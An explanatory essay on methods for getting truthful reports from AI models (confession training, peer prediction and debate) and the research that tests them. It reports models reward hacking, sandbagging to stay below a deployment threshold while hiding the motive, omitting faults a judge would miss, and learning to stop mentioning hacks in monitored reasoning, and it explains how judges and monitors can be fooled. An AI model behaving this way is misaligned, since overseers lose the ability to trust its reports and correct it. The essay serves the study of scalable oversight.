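A model that passes a coding test by cheating therefore keeps its reward for passing, and can earn more by admitting that it cheated. Separating the two rewards removes a common reason to misreport, that the report has other consequences for the reporter. This protects honesty only while developers keep confessions out of the rest of training. If they use confessions to find and train away bad habits, the evolutionary pressure that Bergemann and colleagues describe will favour habits the model doesn't confess.

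The judge doesn't know for certain what the model did, so no proof like the one for the quadratic rule applies, and the scheme depends on how the judge behaves. Suppose a confession earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. A model that has cheated then earns more on average by admitting it than by denying it only if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than false denials.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding problem so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the scorer. Training on the answer's reward will therefore favour cheating. If the model then falsely denies cheating, it might also fool the judge that scores its confession half the time. But if it confesses honestly, it can point to the exact lines that trick the tests. If the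 judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a false denial.

They expect this to be common for two reasons. A model that cheated on purpose already has the evidence, so an honest confession is easy to write. The confession is also easy to check, because the judge only has to verify one stated fault rather than search the whole answer. But a judge could meet the condition for crude cheating and fail it for something subtler.

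### What confession training achieved

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its strongest models in 2025, and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4 per cent of the time. That average includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of its violations that it failed to confess was higher. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 22 per cent if it broke them in a fifth.

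According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. A reward for honesty can't correct this, since it can only get a reporter to say what it knows.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both answers and confessions. The requests specified sentence lengths, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge missed more of these violations as training went on, but the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every violation.

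So the judge still rewarded honest confessions, even though the model could easily fool it about its answers. But word counts suit this method well, because once the model confesses that its first sentence is the wrong length, the judge only has to count the words in that sentence. Many other violations are harder to explain and check.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because those confessions were already mostly right. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

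The results were worse for sandbagging. In this test, the model learns that developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 per cent. After training, it was less likely to fully confess to sandbagging than before. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

A developer most needs to know the missing motive, though Barak and colleagues describe these cases as borderline. A model that couldn't answer the questions would also admit that its answers were wrong. The judge can check whether an answer is wrong but can't see why the model gave it, so the model may lose little reward by leaving out the reason. A developer can get better evidence of the motive by asking the same questions without the deployment warning and checking whether the score rises.

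### When leaving something out pays more

Critics have pointed out that a model can earn more reward by hiding a fault than by confessing it, even when the judge accepts most honest confessions. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge has only a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing. If the model explains what it did, the judge has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. A full confession then succeeds 95 per cent of the time, while one that mentions only a few trivial faults succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, so training will favour the confession that leaves out the tampering.

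The method's developers replied that they were exploring judges with more computing power than the model being examined, and a heavy penalty for omitting any tampering or difficult decision. They also argued that confessing is safer for a model because it can rarely be sure what it will get away with.

In the critics' example, the judge misunderstands 5 per cent of confessions to tampering and notices 0.1 per cent of omissions. If the model loses 1 point for a misunderstood confession, it must lose more than 50 points for a noticed omission before honesty scores higher on average, because 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 × 1. It would incur that penalty only once in a thousand omissions, so training might take a long time to respond. If the judge noticed more than 5 per cent of omissions, honesty would score higher without any extra penalty. Uncertainty about the judge doesn't help by itself, because training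 favours whatever earns the most points on average, which in this example is silence.

Another proposal is to give the model a bonus for admitting something serious. In the example, a bonus of just over 5 per cent of the normal reward would be enough. But if the judge understood the explanation only one time in five, the bonus would have to be about four times the normal reward. A model that had done nothing wrong could then gain by inventing a serious offence, if the judge would believe it more than one time in five.

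Critics also worry that the reward could teach a model to predict what the judge would conclude from reading its answer, rather than report what it knows it did. Either approach earns the same reward when the judge is right, but only predicting the judge earns it when the judge is wrong. The judge's errors consistently favour prediction, so they don't cancel out over many examples as random errors might. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge".

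Defenders answer that the second habit requires accurate guesses about the judge, which may be harder than telling the truth. Developers can also plant opportunities to cheat and reward the model for confessing when it takes them. This works only if the model is also honest about cheating when nobody planted the opportunity, and it may not be if it can recognise the planted ones.

### A penalty that taught a model to stay silent

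In confession training, disclosing misbehaviour does not reduce the reward a model gets for its answer. But training can also penalise disclosure by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

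*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the course of training, words related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

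If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

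Barak and colleagues see confessions as a possible backup if written reasoning becomes less informative, since the method also worked when the model answered without reasoning in writing first. But a confession has a fixed format, so it may miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about and that free reasoning might reveal. In early tests, many of which asked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that used confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions improved the monitor's performance in some cases.

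### How peer prediction scores a report

Peer prediction uses the fact that people who examine the same thing honestly tend to give related reports, so it doesn't need a judge who can recognise the truth.

Suppose two reviewers separately check the same computer programs for security flaws, and each finds a flaw in 20 per cent of them. When one reviewer finds a flaw in a program, the other also finds one 40 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the first finds nothing.

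Paying the reviewers whenever they agree would discourage honesty. A reviewer who has found a flaw still expects the other to report nothing 60 per cent of the time, so she would do better to report nothing too. Peer prediction instead pays her according to how much her report improves a forecast of the other reviewer's report. One common version uses the logarithm

score = ln[P(other's report given hers) / P(other's report)].

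For example, if both report a flaw, her report raises the forecast probability of the other's report from 20 to 40 per cent, so she scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Her report | Score if the other reports a flaw | Score if the other reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.69 | −0.29 |
| No flaw | −0.29 | 0.06 |

If she has found a flaw and the other reviewer is honest, she expects 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29 = 0.10 for reporting it and −0.08 for hiding it. If she has found no flaw, she expects 0.01 for saying so and −0.14 for inventing one. Honesty is better in both cases, even though she expects the other reviewer to disagree when she reports a flaw.

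But honesty is best only because the other reviewer is honest. If the other reviewer says "no flaw" about every program, she does best to say the same, since this earns 0.06 every time and reporting a flaw loses 0.29. Two reviewers who always said "no flaw" without opening a program would each earn about twice as much as two honest reviewers earn on average.

A designer can remove this extra profit by updating the probabilities to match what the reviewers report. If both always say "no flaw", the forecast is certain from the start, so no report can improve it and every score is zero. Honest reviewers then earn more than idle ones. But always saying "no flaw" is still an equilibrium, because neither reviewer can gain by changing her reports alone. Consistent lying is also an equilibrium. If both reviewers always report the opposite of what they find, each report predicts the other as well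 as honest reports would, so they earn the same.

### People found the uninformative equilibria

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams tested peer prediction in a controlled online experiment. Participants played a repeated game in real time and were paid based on their own and other players' reports. They did not naturally settle on the honest equilibrium, and many learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. When payment did not depend on other players' reports, most people were consistently truthful.

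The mechanism therefore seems to have made people less honest than they would have been without its incentives. Unlike the Pittsburgh students, whose misreports lowered their own chance of winning, players who coordinated on one answer had reached an equilibrium of the game. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than reporting strategically. When honesty takes more effort, as it does for a reviewer who must read a long program, people may be less reliably honest without incentives, and the result could be different.

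### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the method to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, calculates how probable one participant's written answer is before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs, so the expert never has to decide which answer is right.

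Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average payoff. The proof assumes that all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how likely different combinations of answers are, an assumption they call unrealistic. Their second proof allows these beliefs to differ within limits and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same population. Neither proof rules out collusion.

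To test the method in training, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used peer prediction scores to pair better answers with worse ones to the same question, and trained the model on 120,000 of these pairs to prefer the better answer. The questions covered 85 subjects, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

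This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model was about 60 times smaller than the participants. Asking a model to judge the answers directly recovered less accuracy, even when the judge was about 50 times larger than the peer prediction expert.

Some features of the experiment favoured honesty. Three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest. The researchers also fixed the pairs of answers before this training began, so the model could not discover answers that score well without being true. A model trained continuously on the score might discover them. For example, a language model usually finds a passage easier to predict when it has just read it, so if every participant gave the same stock answer, a fixed expert could give them all high scores. Copies of one model often answer alike, so they might coordinate more easily than the human players did.

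### Weak experts and dishonest majorities

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers without further training. Language models that judged answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it often worked better as the size gap grew.

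Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the answer alone, so another participant's answer changes its forecast little. A weak expert relies more on the other participant, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and deceptive answers.

Some results don't follow this pattern. In comparisons between honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models used. The highest figure came from an expert nearly five times larger than the participants, and the lowest from an expert less than half their size.

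A method that detects deliberate deception may still be poor at identifying correct answers. In another comparison, scores from an expert with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) were negatively correlated with correctness. When the researchers asked a model of that size to judge correctness directly, it did better than the best peer prediction expert. Peer prediction may therefore be the worse choice when a competent judge is available.

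Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average peer prediction score and accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, which would fit the proof's assumptions better. Shared misconceptions could also contribute. If several models learned the same false fact from similar training text, an honest report of it would help the expert predict the others' answers, and peer prediction would reward the error.

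Most participants in the main tests were honest, so the method might also have worked only because honest answers resembled the majority. The researchers therefore tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and again found that weaker experts tended to do better. They found a similar trend with a model that had become deceptive through training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

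An honest majority still mattered in some cases. With four participants and a Mistral-7B expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

With the smaller expert, a participant that switched from honesty to deception lowered its own score on average, even when the other three were deceptive. An equilibrium proof covers this kind of change, in which one participant switches and the others stay the same. But the training method compares different participants' answers and reinforces the one with the highest score. If a deceptive majority outscores an honest minority, training will reinforce deception even though each deceptive participant would have scored better by being honest.

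## What must hold for the honest side to win a debate?

Peer prediction compares reports without examining the reasons for them, so a deceptive majority can outscore an honest minority. In a debate, an honest model can show the judge what is wrong with a false report.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each model chooses its own answer to a question. After the models make a series of short statements, a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so a model can gain only by beating its opponent.

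Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises only the point most likely to change the judge's mind, so the judge doesn't hear about other things, such as the beaches. The debate ends when one of them has no useful reply. A few statements can therefore settle a question that would take many pages to discuss in full.

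### Narrowing a question to one small claim

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, in which the narrowing is exact. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She must state how many primes are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half with a false count. They repeat this until only one number is left.

| Range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | The half Bob disputes |
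|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 15 and 11 | 51 to 100 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 6 and 5 | 76 to 100 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 89 to 100 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 95 to 100 |
| 95 to 100 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 98 to 100 |
| 98 to 100 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 98 to 99 |
| 98 to 99 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 99 |

The judge only has to add up each pair of counts and check whether 99 is prime. Since 99 = 9 × 11, Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two counts must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves Bob at least one half with a false count to pick. If she had counted honestly, he would have found nothing to dispute. A debate about the primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 rounds.

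The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Here Bob can refute the lie because he knows how many primes each range contains, but working that out for a large range is about as hard as answering the original question.

Irving and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their main theorem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. They prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly short calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, a judge who checks one proposed solution can handle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

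Debate can also save most of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse debates in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 20 bits (zeros or ones) to learn which step Bob disputes and three more to check it. They prove that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, how much the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

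### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which a few steps are false but neither side knows which ones.

Suppose a 617-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it has no factors. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into two ranges and says that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of them does, but he has to guess which. Alice then divides the range he picks, and he has to guess again. To be sure of winning, he would have to find the factor.

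Alice doesn't know the factor either, so Bob is no weaker than she is in this example. She wins because making a long argument with a hidden flaw is easier than finding the flaw.

A judge who responds by distrusting every long argument will reject some honest answers, because an honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can then say that it surely contains a mistake somewhere. Checking a few steps is unlikely to distinguish the honest argument from the obfuscated one, in which almost every step is also correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, so trusting long arguments means accepting some lies.

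Barnes and Christiano admit that the factoring example is simplistic, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that they exist. But for every physics question they were studying, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. A debater can follow their recipe without knowing the right answer. She picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about as likely true as false if her answer is wrong. She then defends that claim the same way, repeating this until the argument is too large to search.

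They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to be searched for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. Researchers have since designed protocols for both kinds of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require one debater to write out the full argument in steps a person could check. The other debater can go through every step, so an honest one doesn't have to guess where a flaw is. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. To train a model to write long contracts, for example, developers would show a human judge only a few sentences from each one.

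The result also covers judges whose answers vary at random. But the debaters must produce the whole argument, however long it is. A programmer following these rules would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This loses the advantage of the prime-counting debate, in which Alice had to justify only the parts that Bob questioned.

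### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) keep this efficiency in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, using a protocol they first published in 2025. Bob now only has to give reasonable odds on where a flaw might be, rather than find it.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
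2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob states how likely each combination of them is to be true, which also gives a probability for each one.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
4. A human judge decides the last claim.

Alice starts with a small reward that is larger, on average, the more probable Bob thinks her answer is. She then gains when Bob's later estimates, or finally the judge's verdict, differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses when they differ in the other direction. Bob gains whatever Alice loses.

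Suppose Alice's answer is right only if 100 subclaims are all true. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says her answer is wrong and gives each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is consistent if he expects exactly one to be false. Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low. If the judge finds it true, which happens 99 times in 100, she gains 0.01, and if the judge finds it false, she loses 0.99. On average, she gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

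Suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and Alice knows it, but a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. She can say that any of them is too low and gain 0.01 every time. The honest argument therefore earns only 0.01 more than the obfuscated one. If each subclaim depended on 100 others in the same way, the difference would be just 0.0001.

The theorem avoids such tiny differences by guaranteeing success only for stable honest arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if an error rate of at most ε in each subclaim makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument above has a ρ of 100, because a 1 per cent error rate in each subclaim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. By contrast, suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

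The argument must also be provable, which means Alice can correctly answer the original question and every subclaim she uses. Under these two conditions, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debate moves down to a subclaim. If she sometimes answers wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to roughly that amount times the share of questions she gets right. With a ρ of 4 and a d of 5, an Alice who is always honest earns at least 1/4,096 of a point on average, and one who is right half the time earns at most about half that if Bob uses that strategy.

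If the only honest argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but Bob can still beat false ones. Barnes doesn't think this solves the original problem. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she replied that it doesn't handle her examples, because it excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims into a form a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

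The protocol also works best when Alice splits each claim into only a few subclaims. The bound on how much computing Bob needs grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim, so his task could become impractical if Alice were allowed dozens.

An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, and three of the co-authors later found and fixed the error.

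### Sampling the evidence at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for stable arguments. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her answer, and lists 66 that she says do. Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support her answer, so at least 17 of those she listed don't. Bob therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking one of these without knowing which they are.

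If Alice lists only 50 papers, one false entry could overturn her majority, and Bob might have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses immediately.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to other ways of combining evidence. Bob chooses how likely he is to sample each subclaim, maximizing his guaranteed chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false. If that maximum chance is 1 in ρ, the argument's fractional block sensitivity is ρ. Li and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

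Bob picks any subclaim, and Alice must support it in the same way. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. If Alice's original answer was false, a debate with d levels exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows the effect when ρ is 4 and each claim depends on 99 others.

| Levels | Minimum chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance | Claims at the bottom of the full argument |
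|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | about 190 | about 970,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 | 9.5 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 1 million | about 3.1 million | 90 billion billion |

Each debate that reaches the bottom needs a human judgment, so testing one answer with five levels would take about 3,070 judgments. That is far fewer than 9.5 billion but still a lot. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking people questions, because the number of judgments must grow in proportion to ρ^d.

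In return, the protocol offers a stronger guarantee. The prover-estimator theorem concerns average performance over many questions and requires Bob to find a good response to Alice's strategy. The new theorem applies to each question separately. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins whatever Bob does. Bob's sampling rule gives him the same minimum chance of exposing a false answer whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, which is the idea behind strategy-proof auctions.

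But the incentive may still be weak. In a five-level debate, a dishonest Alice may lose only one time in 1,024. If winning earns one point, honesty earns only about 0.001 points more than lying on average, just as a small misreport under the quadratic scoring rule lowers the expected score only slightly. Repeating the debate before giving the reward increases the difference but requires more human judgments.

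The protocol can even reward misreporting on a question that has no suitable honest argument. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support Alice's answer. She is right, but she loses automatically if she lists only those 50. If she falsely adds another 16, her argument passes the sensitivity test, and Bob has only a 16 in 66 chance of picking a false entry. She would therefore have about a three in four chance of winning a single one-level debate.

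### Judges, matched abilities and training

The four protocols differ in what they require of the debaters and of training.

| Protocol | Debaters' ability | True answers that can win | What training must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited | Any with a debate of manageable length | Perfect play by both sides |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Moderate for the honest side, unlimited for the liar | Those with an argument that a debater can write out in full | An honest strategy that wins against any opponent |
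| Prover-estimator debate | Similar, with somewhat more computing for Bob | Those with a stable argument that Alice can prove | A near-best strategy for Alice, given that Bob responds to it well |
| Block-sensitivity debate | Alice can answer her own subclaims, and Bob can calculate the sampling odds | Those with an argument of low sensitivity that Alice can prove | Honest play by Alice and correct sampling by Bob |

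All four theorems assume the judge is reliable on the small claim at the end of the debate, though one version of doubly-efficient debate allows for random variation in the judgments. In effect, they define the correct answer as the one that would follow if people judged every small claim in the argument. If people make the same mistake repeatedly, debate can lead to the wrong answer even when both models follow the rules.

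In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards a claim people would misjudge. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a major problem. He was particularly concerned about using such methods to judge AI safety research, because people like to believe new safety schemes will work.

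Judges must also follow the rules of debate, which can feel unnatural. If Alice makes one moving argument and one misleading one, Bob should win by exposing the misleading one, even if the judge still finds her other argument persuasive. In a technical debate, the judge may have to decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises without understanding the terms used. Irving and colleagues think experiments are needed to find out whether people can do this.

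A large difference in ability between the debaters can also let lies succeed, but developers can reduce this risk by using the same model for both sides. In the same discussion, Irving added that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, and suggested letting him see her reasoning or the information she was given.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that it may be unrealistic to expect two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they replace debate with checks on a single model. In their main method, a judge spot-checks some of the human judgments, which works when changing a small share of those judgments wouldn't change the result. The method therefore needs robust reasoning too, and developers must specify the whole computation in advance.

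Training must also find the honest strategy. The prover-estimator theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first, anticipating the other's optimal response. If training gets close enough to such an equilibrium with Alice committing first, she will answer correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε.

This guarantee has strict requirements. To ensure more than 95 per cent accuracy, ε must be 0.01. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, stability and provability may each fail on at most about 2.4 questions in a million. Alice and Bob must also play well enough that neither could gain more than about 0.0000024 points by changing strategy. Training might produce honest answers under looser conditions, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee them.

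The proof also doesn't show developers how to train Bob. It establishes that a good strategy exists by constructing one step by step, but each step uses the true answers, which nobody has in the cases where debate is most useful. Training has to find such a strategy from the results of debates alone. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small models in *When Debate Fails*, and training didn't reach the honest equilibrium.

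Even if training reaches honest play, it may not stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest, gradually forget how to expose lies because they never encounter any, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what debate needs besides good rules, including reliable human judgments, a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough alternatives.

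### What else the judge learns

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The debater can use these choices to influence what the judge comes to believe about matters other than the question under debate.

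## Do judges side with the honest debater?

The proofs in the last section assume a reliable judge, but a real judge can misread an argument, skim it, or stick to what she already believed.

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on their pattern. Suppose two judges are each right 70 per cent of the time. The first errs at random, so an honest debater beats a liar seven times in ten on any question, and training should gradually favour honesty. The second always gets the same 30 per cent of questions wrong, so lying always wins on those questions, and a model that learns to recognise them will learn to lie about them. In its safety case sketch, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects random errors to average out over training, so it worries only about systematic ones.

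Experiments on judges usually assign one debater a true answer and the other a false one, so a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The original design by Irving and colleagues lets both debaters argue for the truth.

### Debates about a hidden text

The first results were discouraging. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long passages, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

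Later researchers hid the passage from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Under these conditions, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

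Hiding the text from the judge matters because the debaters can then supply facts she lacks. Suppose the question is whether a character in a story knew about a letter. A judge who has not seen the story can only guess, but a debater can quote the sentence in which the character opens the envelope. If the judge can already see all the relevant facts, debate can help only by improving her reasoning about them, which has proved harder. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps on such tasks only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

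Michael and colleagues found that in 38 per cent of mistaken verdicts after debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29 per cent the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25 per cent the judge had ended the debate after one round. A mistake could have several causes. Khan and colleagues mostly blamed the honest debaters, who often failed to use the quotation that would have settled the question, though inattentive judges were also a common cause.

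AI judges may pick the wrong side because their own reasoning is faulty. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Refuting a lie may be easier than telling one, but the honest debater can still lose if the judge doesn't recognise the refutation.

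### People who start with a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues used subjects that most people know little about, rather than a hidden text. They wrote ten pairs of statements on each of ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks no one has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will naturally lean towards the false statement.

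Participants first said what they believed about the general subject, then picked one of the two specific statements. Next, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and picked again. Another group instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The researchers analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments.

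| What participants saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| A debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvement in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is statistically significant, and it comes from a sample of 92 people. Of the 54 who began with the wrong statement, 19 (35 per cent) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right statement (11 per cent) switched to the wrong one. The single adviser changed more minds, but moved about as many people from right to wrong (18 of 41) as from wrong to right (16 of 39). The adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly.

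The 16-point gain is probably too high an estimate, because this group happened to start unusually low. The third and fourth rows show people who had read the same kind of debate and had not yet discussed it with anyone. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, a smaller but much more reliable gain.

For the last row, participants read a debate on one point and then answered a question about another point in the same subject. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than chance.

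### Is 57.6 per cent good enough?

With two options, guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so 57.6 per cent is not far above chance. If 92 people chose by tossing a coin, they would do at least this well about one time in eleven. The larger group of 324 clearly beat chance but still sided with the liar four times in ten.

The figure also depends on who took part. About half the participants held a mistaken belief about the general subject, though Carro and colleagues had not recruited them for it. Where the groups with correct and mistaken beliefs were uneven, the researchers removed responses at random from the larger one. Among the 92, people with a correct general belief improved from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent, and people with a mistaken one from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent. At those rates, an audience with only one mistaken person in five would have reached about 65 per cent.

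The rise in accuracy from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent is the study's most encouraging result for informing citizens, but its most worrying for training AI. Debaters are rewarded for winning, and among these judges the false statement still won more often than the true one. With only 45 people, this could be chance, but judges with mistaken general beliefs ended below 50 per cent in every version of the experiment. A model trained on such judges' decisions would get more reward for confirming a popular misconception than for correcting it, even though each debate made the judges more accurate.

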